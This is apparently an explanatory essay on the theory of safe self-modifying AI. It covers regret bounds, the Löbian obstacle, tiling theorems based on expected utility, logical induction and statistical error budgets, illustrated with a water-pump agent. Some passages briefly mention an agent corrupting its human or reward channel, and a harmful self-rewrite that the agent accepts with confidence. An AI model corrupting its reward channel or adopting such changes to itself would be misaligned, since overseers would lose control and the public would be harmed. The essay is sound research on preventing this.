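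Whether good performance implies alignment depends on the utility function in the theorem. Suppose the pump program's utility measures the supply of safe water, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its designers prove that its regret is at most 0.01. The city's expected result is then within 0.01 of the best that any policy could achieve. If the utility measures only pressure, the same theorem guarantees that the program will be very good at maintaining pressure, even if it does so by pumping untreated river water.

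Kosoy argues that a regret bound can be meaningful even if the designers can't perfectly describe what they want in advance, because the algorithm need not have direct access to the true rewards. A theorem can measure regret by rewards that the agent has to learn about, for example by watching a human or by sometimes handing a choice to a trusted advisor. A low bound then implies that the agent has learned enough about those rewards to act well.

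Such theorems need assumptions about the human, and these can be strong. Kosoy's 2018 bound for learning from demonstrations assumes that, at every step, the human is at least as likely to take the optimal action as any other. She gives the example of someone who turns down a game of chess against Garry Kasparov for a stake of $100. An AI that could beat Kasparov cannot tell from the refusal whether the person is afraid of losing, doesn't want more money, or thinks there is something bad about chess. Asking the human to provide the rewards directly avoids this difficulty, but the agent may then gain by corrupting the human or the reward channel.

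In 2023 Kosoy also proposed a criterion for alignment itself, which an AI meets if it approximately maximizes the user's expected utility, calculated with the user's own beliefs. The user would be rational to choose such an AI, and it could still do much better than the user because it may have more evidence or computing power. The criterion averages over the user's beliefs, so it does not by itself guarantee a good result in every environment the user considers possible.

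Strong guarantees may also not exist for agents of human ability or above. The confidence rule chooses between two levers that its designers specified in advance, while a general agent has to discover new concepts. In 2018 Kosoy distinguished algorithms that are feasible only with a small number of hypotheses from those that remain feasible with the full range an agent needs. She knew of guarantees for the second kind only in narrow settings, such as environments with few states.

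### Why the Löbian obstacle does not arise

The Löbian obstacle affects agents that act only on proofs. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) considers such agents, which approve a self-modification only if they can find a proof in its favour. If the successor follows the same rule, the parent knows that the successor will have some proof but has not seen it, so the parent needs the general principle that whatever their shared theory T proves is true.

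Designers who prove a regret bound do not need this principle, because their theorem is not about what T can prove. They too rely on T, but once they have proved the bound in T, they can assert it directly. Löb's theorem applies to their theory as much as to the agent's, but it does not block any step they need.

The agent has no proof requirement to pass on to later versions of itself. A bound on the pump program's regret already covers what the program will do after ten years of learning, so the program does not have to approve the new version of itself that each day's data produces. For an agent that changes only through learning, the designers' theorem replaces the trust in its later self that the proof-based agent needed.

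The theorem covers only the algorithm that the designers analysed, not a replacement for it. Suppose the pump program may install new code only if it can prove in T that the new code has low regret. It could approve the confidence rule by checking Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's proof, since the rule only computes and compares scores. But if the new code will choose its own replacement in the same way, the program can establish only that T will prove low regret for some later algorithm. To conclude that the regret will actually be low, it must again infer truth from provability. The regret approach therefore avoids this obstacle by dropping the proof requirement, and requiring proofs of regret bounds for successors could bring the obstacle back.

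Kosoy presented the 2018 agenda as a way to repair AIXI, not as an answer to Löb's theorem. One of AIXI's defects is its assumption that nothing in the environment can alter the agent's program. She expected a theory of self-modification to become possible once researchers had dealt with this assumption and with environments more complex than the agent. The idea that regret bounds can replace an agent's proofs about its successor is therefore mostly an interpretation of her work, though it fits her view that designers should establish alignment by proving such bounds.

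### Three observations on self-improvement

In 2018, Kosoy wrote a short section on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself better at improving itself. She did not consider the subject a high priority, because there was little rigorous support for the idea that this process would lead to very rapid growth in ability, and it was far from clear that the first general AI would improve itself this way. She still thought it deserved some attention because it could shed light on such growth and might have uses in decision theory. The section contains three observations about how to approach the subject, but no theorem.

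She first suggests treating the dangers of self-modification as traps, because an AI may be unable to undo a bad change to its own code. At first the AI would only propose changes, each with a plain-language explanation of why it is safe and useful, and an advisor would decide whether to accept them. To keep the explanations honest, the AI would choose only from those the advisor might have written.

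Kosoy also suggests viewing self-modification as a game whose players are all the possible versions of the agent, with one version in control at a time. A guarantee for such games would apply to self-modifying agents.

Kosoy's last observation is that self-improvement might consist mainly of fitting the agent's algorithm to its hardware. She expects the initial algorithm to run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its task, and probably to have a regret bound close to the best possible. The gains from self-improvement could still be large. An algorithm that takes a billion times n² operations and one that takes ten times n² both run in polynomial time, but the second is 100 million times faster. Each improvement would speed up the search for the next, until the agent reached the best implementation its hardware allows. Kosoy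 asks whether progress could be exponential for part of that time.

If Kosoy is right, successors will differ from the original agent mainly in speed. Fallenstein's argument for proof assumed instead that much smarter agents will build the millionth successor on principles the first one doesn't know. A parent has less to worry about if every successor runs a faster version of an algorithm that its designers have already analysed. It would still need assurance that the faster code computes the same thing, but this is closer to ordinary program verification. But Kosoy offers the idea only as a possibility, and nobody had such an initial algorithm in 2018.

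### Results since 2018

The 2023 overview approaches self-improvement through metacognitive agents. Besides acting on the outside world, such an agent can run programs on an internal computer and learn from their outputs. It can use what it learns to plan better, and perhaps to improve its own way of learning. Kosoy later published a definition of recursive metalearning for these agents. Roughly, the agent must be able to learn that a particular prior is good and then use that prior in its further learning, with a good enough regret bound throughout. The definition makes one kind of self-improvement precise, but Kosoy's note does not prove that any agent satisfies it.

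Other work has extended the theory of regret bounds without dealing with self-modification. Kosoy's master's thesis analyses regret for a type of bandit problem in which the agent's hypotheses leave some probabilities unspecified. Such hypotheses are part of infra-Bayesianism, her approach to environments too complex for the agent to model fully. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, by Appel and Kosoy, extends the most general known theory of regret bounds for bandits and reinforcement learning to this setting, though its bounds are slightly looser.

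Apparently, no one has yet published a regret bound for an agent that can replace its own learning algorithm. The closest result is in *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, unsigned working notes that combine learning with a tiling theorem based on expected utility. If the agent's errors about its own future best choices cost it at most ε, no self-modification looks better to it by more than ε. This does not show that the agent will tile, because tiling also requires the errors to shrink to zero as it learns.

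A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, who had not studied Kosoy's work closely, tentatively classed it with theories of AI that can improve itself in some respects while one level of its design stays fixed. The description fits the theorems published so far, which guarantee the performance of a fixed algorithm, however much it learns.

### Does a rational agent need logic?

In 2019 Kosoy debated Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, on whether a theory of rational agents needs logic. They already agreed on a good deal. In the comments on Lukas Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Kosoy called MIRI's whole approach to decision theory confused because it assumes that researchers can study how an agent should decide, given a model of the world, without asking how it learned the model. Demski strongly agreed that the two questions belong together.

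Kosoy's example was Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave a second one. Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or both. Kosoy observed that if the problem repeats, any reinforcement learning algorithm will learn to take one box because it gets more money that way.

Demski asked about an agent that meets the predictor so rarely, and discounts the future so steeply, that taking both boxes always looks better at the time. Kosoy answered that such an agent should take both, because it prefers an immediate gain. Demski did not think this was just a matter of preferences. If the predictor can study the agent's code before the first round, a one-boxing agent does better from the start. Kosoy allowed that an agent expecting problems of this general type might want to build a successor that can commit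 in advance. Her approach can therefore give an agent a reason to build a different kind of successor, but it does not yet provide a way to choose one.

Demski's case for logic starts from an analogy with prediction. An agent ultimately wants reward, but it learns a lot by predicting its observations, because predictions produce plenty of feedback. Logic could help in a similar way, since an agent can make up puzzles, test its reasoning on them and improve without new data from the world. For example, once a chess player knows the rules, thinking time limits its progress more than a lack of real games does. Demski expects advanced agents to learn from imagined cases like this and wants a theory that explains why it works.

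A regret bound refers only to expected utility, but the algorithm Kosoy uses to prove such bounds, posterior sampling, makes predictions. It draws an environment at random from the agent's current beliefs and follows the best policy for that environment. Prediction thus enters her theory because it helps achieve low regret. She knew of no comparable model in which logic helps achieve low regret, and said she would be very interested to be proved wrong.

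Demski had worried that standard regret theory might be unable to explain even the value of prediction, because a learner that keeps whichever strategies earn the most reward could always have a predictive model hidden inside one of them. However, Nayebi (2026) proves in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that an agent with low average regret must have a model of the world and a memory that works like a set of beliefs. This supports Kosoy's view of prediction, but leaves open whether an agent also needs logic.

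Demski and Kosoy disagreed about proofs when discussing agents that can read each other's source code. Demski wanted to explain how such agents could treat a single game as if they had played it many times. Kosoy would study a large population of learning agents that meet in pairs, play once and see each other's code, so that they learn from experience how to reason about code. She found the model in which agents try to prove theorems "poorly motivated". She was talking about games between agents, not about an agent that has to approve its own successor. The remark shows how little she expects from theorem-proving agents in general, but it isn't an argument that designers can trust a self-modifying agent without proofs.

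Researchers who use logic do not necessarily expect AI systems to be theorem provers. A MIRI researcher, commenting on a description of the institute's work by the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, wrote that practical advanced systems will almost certainly not be based on logic. The researcher used logic because any general AI will have to manage uncertainty about conclusions it lacks the means to deduce. Demski likewise did not want agents to prove theorems about every program that takes too long to run. He thought an agent could learn to judge harder programs by practising on ones it can run.

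Kosoy saw merit in this and proposed an early version of the metacognitive agent as a way to obtain it without formal logic. Suppose the pump program has learned from a few observations that the pressure in the pipes follows a short formula, but the formula takes an hour to compute and the pump program must act every minute. A much longer program computes the same values in a second. The pump program would need an enormous number of observations to discover this faster program from the pipes alone. If it has a computer to experiment on, it can use its idle time to learn that the faster program agrees with the formula, and then rely on the faster program. Kosoy sketched a regret bound for such an agent, with separate requirements for mathematical and physical data, but had not worked out the details.

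Demski thought the underlying difference was that Kosoy had a fairly fixed notion of regret and wanted algorithms that achieve it, while he was still looking for a notion that captured what he wanted to understand. Kosoy replied that she was doing both. One of Demski's main examples was logical induction, Scott Garrabrant's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Kosoy credited the method with moving her towards incomplete models, but did not think logic was the important part. The algorithm behind Appel and Kosoy's later regret bound forms its beliefs in a similar way and then acts on them, but the agent proves no theorems.

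Demski also pointed out that agents which learn by trial and error don't get things right on the first try, whereas an agent that reasons well can try many options in thought before it acts. This matters for successors because an agent that overwrites its own code may not get a second try. Kosoy replied that learning theory is the study of which guarantees are possible for agents in general, not a description of one special kind of agent. If a guarantee is proved impossible, even an agent that uses logic can't have it.

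In 2018 she complained that most known regret bounds assume an agent that can try something and see the result many times, although a superintelligent AI should be able to succeed at some important tasks on its first attempt. She hoped to prove better bounds by using structure in the world, such as the separation between fast and slow processes, that would let an agent extrapolate from what it already knows.

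## Trust based on expected utility

An agent that reasons with probabilities can judge its successor without proving anything about it. It compares the expected utility of leaving the successor alone with that of changing it, and changes it only if a change looks better. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, drawing on a MIRI workshop, argued that the Löbian obstacle may not block this kind of trust.

### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

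Armstrong replaced "T proves φ" with "the agent gives φ a probability of at least 1 − a" and asked whether Löb's theorem still holds. If it does, then with a = 0.1, an agent that can prove "if I give φ a probability of at least 90%, then φ is true" can also prove φ.

The agent can disprove 0 = 1, so it knows that it gives 0 = 1 a probability close to zero. It can therefore prove the sentence "if I give 0 = 1 a probability of at least 90%, then 0 = 1", because it knows the condition is false. If Löb's theorem applied to these probabilities, the agent could then prove 0 = 1. A consistent agent can't do that, so the theorem must fail here. An agent that relies on proofs can't use the same argument, because it would have to prove its theory T consistent to know that T does not prove 0 = 1.

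The original proof relies on the principle that anything provable is provably provable, which holds only approximately for probabilities. An agent that gives φ a probability of at least 1 − a can know this about itself only with a small margin of error. The margin can be arbitrarily small, but if it were zero, Löb's proof would work again. The margin also protects the agent from a probabilistic version of the liar paradox, which uses the sentence "the agent gives this sentence a probability below 30%". This sentence is true if the agent gives it 29% and false if the agent gives it 30%. An agent that knows its own probabilities only approximately can give the sentence a probability extremely close to 30% and remain unsure whether that probability is below 30%.

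Armstrong's argument removes an obstacle, but it does not show that any agent will trust its successor. The theory of probability he had in mind, by Paul Christiano and colleagues, also did not include a way to compute the probabilities.

### Trust as having no wish to change the successor

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches the first tiling theorems along these lines. It defines trust between agent-moments, each of which is an agent at the point of making a single decision. One agent-moment trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. The definition depends on which modifications are available, because an agent might leave its successor alone only because it cannot make the one change it wants. A set of properties tiles if an agent's earlier moments trust its later ones, even when the earlier moments could remove those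 properties.

The two moments need not belong to the same agent. If the first agent is a human and the second is an AI system, the question is whether people would have reason to wish that an AI of a given design were different. If the roles are reversed, trust means the AI is content to let people act as they choose, even when they want to modify it.

In the formal model, a policy assigns an action to each observation, which includes the agent's memory. Some actions are self-modifications, which force the agent to take a particular action at another observation. For example, the pump program might overwrite its own rules at midnight to make itself open valve B at noon. Demski and colleagues pair each self-modification with an imitation that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. A policy's effective policy replaces each self-modification with its imitation and includes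 the forced actions directly. Under its effective policy, the pump program would imitate the overwrite at midnight and still open valve B at noon.

The theorems need an assumption that the environment is fair, because an environment could otherwise punish agents simply for not modifying themselves. Demski and colleagues consider it fair to punish an agent for walking east, since it could walk another way, but unfair to punish it for being written in C++. Their first version of the assumption is policy fairness:

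*If two policies have the same effective policy, they have the same expected utility.*

### Choosing a whole policy at once

The theorems concern updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent judges its options by the probabilities it started with, so it does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

Counterfactual mugging illustrates the difference between agents that update on what they observe and updateless agents. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. An agent that updates on seeing heads refuses, because paying would then only lose it $10. Before the toss, the same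 agent would prefer to rewrite itself into one that pays, so it does not trust its later self. An updateless agent pays and has no reason to rewrite itself.

UDT 1.1 compares all complete policies by expected utility and picks the best. Under policy fairness, it never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification, because the agent can do equally well without modifying itself. The effective policy of a policy with self-modification contains no self-modifications, so that effective policy is its own effective policy. The two policies therefore have the same effective policy and, by fairness, the same expected utility.

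The agent may still be indifferent between the two. Policy fairness also leaves out the pump program's original reason for a rewrite, which was to search more schedules before each decision. If only outward behaviour counts, faster code helps only through the actions it leads to, and an agent that has compared every policy already knows the best actions.

Demski and colleagues call this result "not very satisfying". A single calculation determines every action, so the agent has no later decision to trust. A powerful agent can't realistically work out its response to every possible observation in advance, and under the Vingean principle, a theorem about trust should not require it to.

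### Choosing one action at a time

In Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, the agent waits for an observation and then picks the best response to it according to its initial probabilities. It treats its choices at other observations as uncertain, which is closer to the situation of an agent with a successor, but it can fail to coordinate with itself.

Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is now the second round, and asks again. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it believes with probability q that it presses red in the other round, red is worth 5q dollars and green 10(1 − q). Red looks better whenever q is above two thirds, so the agent can end up with $5 when $10 was available. It would strictly prefer to press green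 if it could also force itself to press green in the other round.

To exclude such cases, Demski and colleagues assume policy coordination, which means that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions must also look at least as good when considered alone. The button problem violates this assumption because pressing green both times is better overall, but pressing green looks worse on its own.

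If policy fairness and policy coordination hold, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it strictly preferred one at some observation. The effective version of its policy is equally good overall, by fairness. Coordination then implies that the action this version takes at that observation looks at least as good as the self-modification. That action modifies nothing, which contradicts the strict preference.

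The agent's trust here depends almost entirely on the coordination assumption. Demski and colleagues object that the agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good, not because of anything it knows about how it makes them.

### Trusting a choice without knowing what it will be

The third theorem replaces the earlier assumptions with five others. The pump program's midnight decision illustrates what each contributes. The program can either overwrite its rules so that it will open valve B at noon or leave the noon decision to its later self.

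1. Limited self-modification: overwriting changes one later action and cannot trigger further self-modifications.
2. Fine-grained fairness: overwriting is worth exactly as much as pretending to overwrite, given that the program will open B at noon. This can't exceed the value of the best pair of midnight and noon actions.
3. Faith in joint argmax: the program expects to do at least as well as that best pair if its noon action is "whichever one belongs to the best pair", even though it doesn't know which action this is.
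4. Action coordination: the program is certain that the noon action in the best pair is also the one that looks best at noon on its own.
5. Knowledge of decision procedure: the program is certain that at noon it will take whatever action then looks best. The condition on its noon action therefore adds nothing it did not already believe, and can be dropped.

Overwriting the noon rule is therefore worth no more than the best midnight action that leaves it alone. The program never has to predict whether it will open A or B. It trusts its later self because it knows how that self will decide, as the Vingean principle requires.

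Faith in joint argmax is still a strong assumption. Suppose the program rates opening B at 0.9 and opening A at 0.8, and thinks its noon calculation is equally likely to select either. It would then value "whatever I choose at noon" at 0.85, and forcing B at midnight would look better by 0.05. The assumption rules this out by requiring the program to value its unknown choice at 0.9 or more. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and concede that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle. The unsigned notes on tiling without omniscience replace it with a limit on the size of such errors.

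The limit on self-modification is also severe. Demski and colleagues expect that later work can relax it, but cannot remove it entirely for agents that learn. An agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it cannot see all the consequences in any finite time.

Demski has said in an online discussion that he lost interest in the Löbian approach because results of this kind can be strong enough without it. Like Kosoy, he thinks it more promising to prove safety properties of a whole system than to have an agent prove that every action meets a criterion.

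### Self-trust in logical induction

The third theorem requires the agent to hold sensible beliefs about its own future calculations. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows that a computable system can have such beliefs. It treats the system's probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the system's probability for that sentence on day n is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction produces theorems. The system is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can generate in polynomial time makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

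To build one, Garrabrant and colleagues combine all these strategies into a single trader, then set each day's prices so that this trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any possible world. Its total gain over all days is therefore at most $1.

A logical inductor learns to set its probability for a sentence equal to the probability it expects to have later. It also learns a form of self-trust, which can be written roughly as

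P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

Suppose the pump program doubts that a new scheduling routine always finishes within a minute. If it assumes that next week it will be more than 95% confident that the routine does, then under that assumption it is at least about 95% confident today. An inductor can infer that whatever its later self strongly believes is probably true, whereas the proof-based agent could not infer that whatever its successor proves is true.

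Sentences that refer to the system's own probabilities are an exception. One example is "next week I will give this sentence a probability below 50%". If next week's probability is 50% or more, the sentence is false, so a present system that supposes this should reject the sentence and disagree with its later self. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that precise access to its later probabilities would let the present system outperform its later self on such sentences. The theorem therefore uses a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one.

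Inductors also learn to trust their axioms to a limited extent. An inductor that uses Peano arithmetic learns to expect no contradiction in proofs up to any length that a computable function specifies. But its probability that arithmetic is consistent for proofs of every length never approaches 1. The belief about proofs of limited length may be enough for an agent whose successors will only ever use such proofs.

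However, self-trust applies to the beliefs the inductor itself will hold after running the same algorithm for more days. It does not cover a successor that runs different code.

### What Kosoy finds missing

Kosoy objects that logical induction is entirely about beliefs, while she wants guarantees about how well an agent achieves its goals. She once asked Demski why an agent should care whether traders could exploit its beliefs if nobody in its environment can make those trades. He accepted this as a weakness, but thought the approach was justified by the many properties it yields that are attractive for other reasons. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their logical induction algorithm does not make decisions.

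She also objects that the guarantees hold only in the long run, without useful rates. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that part of this problem is unavoidable. Suppose a computable function gave, for each sentence and each probability below 1, a deadline by which the sentence must exceed that probability if it is provable. A program could then search for a proof of any sentence while checking its probability against these deadlines. If the sentence were provable, the search would eventually find a proof. If it were not, its probability would never approach 1, so it would eventually miss a deadline. The program would therefore decide provability for every sentence, which no program can do. The result does not rule out useful rates for narrower classes of sentences.

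An inductor learns slowly partly because it receives theorems in a fixed order, whereas Kosoy's metacognitive agent would choose which programs to run. Kosoy adds that logical induction does not account for the amount of computation required and does not use what it learns to improve its own learning.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) defines rationality for agents that cannot work out every logical fact and that repeatedly face decision problems, such as bets on digits of π or games against other agents. *New paper infra bayesian decision estimation theory* describes Appel and Kosoy's algorithm, which adds a rule for balancing exploration against the use of its inductor-like beliefs.

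Combining logical induction with UDT has proved harder. UDT acts on its initial probabilities, and an inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything because it has done little computation. Demski and colleagues want the agent to act as if it had updated whenever updating is to its advantage. They illustrate this with a counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them, and pay only if the estimated probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. The agent should treat the results of further computation in the same way as the practice tosses, but Demski and colleagues have only a conjecture about how to achieve this.

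### A bad rewrite that looks good

The three grounds for trust give different assurances when an agent is wrong about a rewrite. Suppose someone offers the pump program new code that lowers the pressure at night to reduce leaks. The program assigns 95% probability to the pipes being sound, in which case the new code is an improvement. The pipes are in fact cracked, so low pressure would let dirty groundwater in. Assume that the choice is permanent and that no policy does better than both the old code and the new code.

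| | Pipes sound (95%) | Pipes cracked (5%) | Average by the program's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility with the new code | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.9125 |
| Utility with the present code | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.9000 |
| Regret with the new code | 0 | 0.70 | 0.0350 |
| Regret with the present code | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0475 |

A program that maximizes expected utility accepts the new code. Afterwards it would not choose to change its successor back, so it trusts the successor by the definition in *Understanding Trust*, even though the successor lets dirty water into the mains by lowering the pressure at night. The tiling theorems do not rule this out, because they concern expected utility calculated with the agent's own probabilities. If their assumptions hold, the program does not strictly prefer the new code, but only because it would lower the pressure at night even without it.

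A program that acts only on proofs needs a proof that the water will stay safe before it accepts a rewrite. If its axioms are true, no such proof exists, so it refuses, however confident it is. It would also refuse a good rewrite if its axioms did not determine whether the pipes are sound. If the axioms wrongly state that the pipes are sound, it may find a proof and accept the rewrite.

A worst-case regret bound holds for the actual condition of the pipes, provided that the class of environments it covers includes cracked pipes. Suppose the designers have proved that the program's regret is at most 0.1 whether the pipes are cracked or sound. Accepting the rewrite when the pipes are cracked gives a regret of 0.7, so the program can accept it with a probability of at most one in seven, whatever it believes. An algorithm that always keeps the present code meets this bound, since its regret never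 exceeds 0.05. If the program could undo the switch, it could also try the new code. With an effective horizon of 1,000 nights, a trial of the first 50 nights would give a regret of about 0.034 if the pipes are cracked and none if they are sound, provided that 50 nights are enough to tell which is the case.

A Bayesian regret bound gives much less protection here. Maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing average regret over the prior, so the program that accepts the rewrite also has the lowest possible average regret, 0.035. Because cracked pipes have a prior probability of only 0.05, this average allows a regret of 0.035/0.05 = 0.7 when the pipes are cracked, which is the program's actual regret in that case.

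## What a regret bound says about a single action

In the last example, the regret bound was 0.1 and the loss from accepting the bad rewrite was 0.7, so the chance of accepting it was at most 0.1/0.7, or one in seven. The same division limits the chance of any action at any time, with a correction for discounting.

### From total regret to one fatal action

A state sums up everything about the present situation that matters for the future. Kosoy writes V(s) for the highest expected utility that any policy can obtain from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) for the highest it can obtain if its first action is a. Both use the same scale from 0 to 1 as regret. The value that an action gives up is

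loss(s, a) = V(s) − Q(s, a).

The loss is zero for the best action and never negative, since no first action can lead to more reward than the best policy obtains. When the bird presses the worse lever, for example, its loss is 0.4 × (1 − γ), because the press yields 0.4 fewer seeds on average and does not affect later presses.

Q(s, a) consists of the immediate reward, weighted by 1 − γ, plus γ times the expected V of the next state. The loss at step t is therefore

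V(sₜ) − (1 − γ)rₜ − γ × (expected V of the next state).

Multiply each step's loss by γᵗ and add them all up. On average, the last term of each step cancels the first term of the next. Only V of the starting state and the agent's own expected utility remain, and the difference between these is the regret:

Reg = expected value of (loss₀ + γ loss₁ + γ² loss₂ + …)

This is a case of the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) uses the same cancellation to compare any two policies. The formula applies to a single run without resets, and the agent may learn during the run.

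Since no term is negative, good behaviour later on cannot make up for an earlier loss. Call an action fatal if it gives up at least v, and let p be the probability that the agent takes at least one fatal action by step t. Whenever this happens, the sum contains a term of at least γᵗv. If regret is at most r, then

p ≤ r / (γᵗ × v).

Here v is an absolute amount. An action that reduces what the best policy could still obtain from 0.6 to 0 has a v of 0.6.

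| Effective horizons elapsed | Limit on p for r = 0.01, v = 1 | Limit on p for r = 0.01, v = 0.1 | Limit on p for r = 0.001, v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 27% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 74% | 0.74% |
| 3 | 20% | none | 2.0% |
| 4 | 55% | none | 5.5% |
| 5 | none | none | 15% |

If the pump program has an effective horizon of one year and a regret of at most 0.01, the chance that it wrecks a perfect water supply during its first three years is at most about 20%. The regret bound alone cannot give a tighter limit. A program that runs the pumps perfectly for 4.6 years and then is certain to wreck the network has a regret of 0.01, because what happens after 4.6 effective horizons carries only 1% of the weight.

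### What the limit leaves out

Like the regret bound itself, the limit does not certify any particular action, and it covers only mistakes. If even the best policy must accept a 2% risk of a burst main, an agent that takes the same risk has no regret, whether or not the main bursts.

*Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) points out that a few severe mistakes and many small ones can produce the same regret. A pump program with a 1% chance of wrecking a perfect supply at the first step, and no other mistakes, has a regret of 0.01, and so does one that always delivers 99% of the achievable supply. In medicine, the same regret could come from rare severe complications or from frequent minor side effects.

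Dann and colleagues also prove that an algorithm with sublinear expected regret on every two-armed bandit has to keep trying both arms forever. If it could stop trying the second arm for good, it could also do so after the same results in another bandit where that arm is better, and its regret would then grow in proportion to time. The bird loses only a fraction of a seed when it retries a lever, but retrying a bad valve setting could do much more damage.

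"Unifying PAC and Regret" proposes a stricter standard, Uniform-PAC, for tasks divided into episodes. An algorithm meets it if, with high probability, the number of episodes in which its policy falls short of the best by more than ε is bounded for every ε at once. Such an algorithm converges to the best policy with high probability, which low regret does not guarantee. But the standard still allows some large mistakes, and even a single one may be unacceptable in a water network.

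*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* weighs catastrophes over time without discounting. It treats the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the goal is to maximize the product of these chances. A 1% risk multiplies the product by 0.99 whether it comes in the first round or the millionth.

The limit on p also does not cover harms that the utility function leaves out, such as untreated river water when the function measures only pressure. If the designers include a harm, the protection depends on how much they make it lower utility. With r = 0.01, the probability of a harm that lowers utility by 0.1 is limited to 10% at the start, while the probability of one that lowers it by 0.005 has no limit.

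### Episodic and lifelong regret

Many published regret bounds do not measure loss over a single life. Kosoy describes two versions of episodic learning. In one, the environment returns to its starting state after every episode. In the other, the environment does not reset, but regret compares the agent only with a policy that behaves as the agent did in all earlier episodes and optimally in the current one. Both then start the current episode with the damage from any earlier disaster, so regret for that episode does not include the lasting harm.

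Suppose the pump program wrecks the network in its first week, after which no policy can supply any water. An ideal program would have earned 1 every week. By the second episodic definition, the program's regret is 1 in the first week and 0 in every later week, because nothing it could do by then would help. After 100 weeks, its average regret is 0.01 and still falling. Lifelong regret compares it with a program that never wrecked the network, so its average loss is 1 per week however long the comparison runs.

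Kosoy notes that a policy can enter a trap and still have sublinear episodic regret. Algorithms designed for low episodic regret over very general classes of environments explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

The same thing can happen without episodes. *Slowly Changing Adversarial Bandit Algorithms are Efficient for Discounted MDPs* (2022) considers a single run with discounting, but defines regret as the sum over steps of V\*(sₜ) − Vₜ(sₜ), the best policy's value minus the current policy's value, both starting from the state the agent has reached. Once the network is wrecked, both values are zero, so regret stops growing. The table's limit on p holds only if regret is measured from the original starting state.

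### One bound for many modifications

The best regret-based reply to Yudkowsky's argument about accumulating risk is that the formula for p does not include the number of modifications. If the bound covers overwriting code as an action, p limits the chance of even one ruinous overwrite by step t, whether the program makes ten overwrites or a billion.

For example, with r = 0.01 and v = 1, a billion rewrites within the first effective horizon have a combined risk of at most 2.7%. Their average risk is at most 2.7 in 100 billion, close to the one in 100 billion that Fallenstein asked of each rewrite. The designers get this from one theorem about the whole lifetime, without having to test any individual rewrite to that standard. The reply is conditional so far, because no published bound seems to cover such rewrites. Discounting also weakens the reply for rewrites that come many effective horizons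 later.

In the comments on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, one reader pointed out that if the chances of failure at successive modifications are 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, their total stays below 2%. Another asked why the chances would fall like this if the failures were independent.

In the same discussion, Fallenstein explained Steinhardt's suggestion about martingales. In the example, a civilization controls a share X of the universe's resources and is lost for good if X ever reaches 0. If its strategy never lets the expected future share drop below the present one, its chance of surviving forever is at least X. Fallenstein thought this mostly restated the problem, because it does not show how to find such a strategy. Yudkowsky could not see where the underlying statistical guarantees would come from, because a test based on independent samples becomes invalid whenever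 the context shifts.

In the regret approach, V(s) can serve as X. Regret is the total discounted amount by which the agent's own choices are expected to reduce V, and the designers' theorem bounds it for a whole class of environments.

### Error budgets for a series of changes

Statistical tests can make the risks shrink by demanding stronger evidence for each new change. Suppose the designers will accept a total probability δ of ever adopting a bad change. They can allow the i-th test an error probability of

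δ / (i(i + 1)).

Because 1/(i(i + 1)) equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1), all terms except the first cancel in the sum, so the allowances for an infinite series of tests add up to exactly δ. The chance of at least one error cannot exceed this sum, even if the errors depend on each other. With δ = 0.05, the first test may err with probability at most 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%.

Wu and colleagues use this schedule in a 2026 revision of their work on the statistical Gödel machine. Their system runs each candidate against the current version on the same tasks. A candidate that does well in a short screening goes on to a confirmation test with fresh data, and only confirmation tests use up the budget. The procedure guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system never adopts a change that fails to improve the average score.

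The extra evidence this requires grows slowly. If each comparison gives a score difference between −1 and 1, an observed average gain of 0.1 passes a test based on Hoeffding's inequality at level α after about 200 × ln(1/α) comparisons. With δ = 0.05, the first change needs about 740 comparisons and the billionth needs about 8,900.

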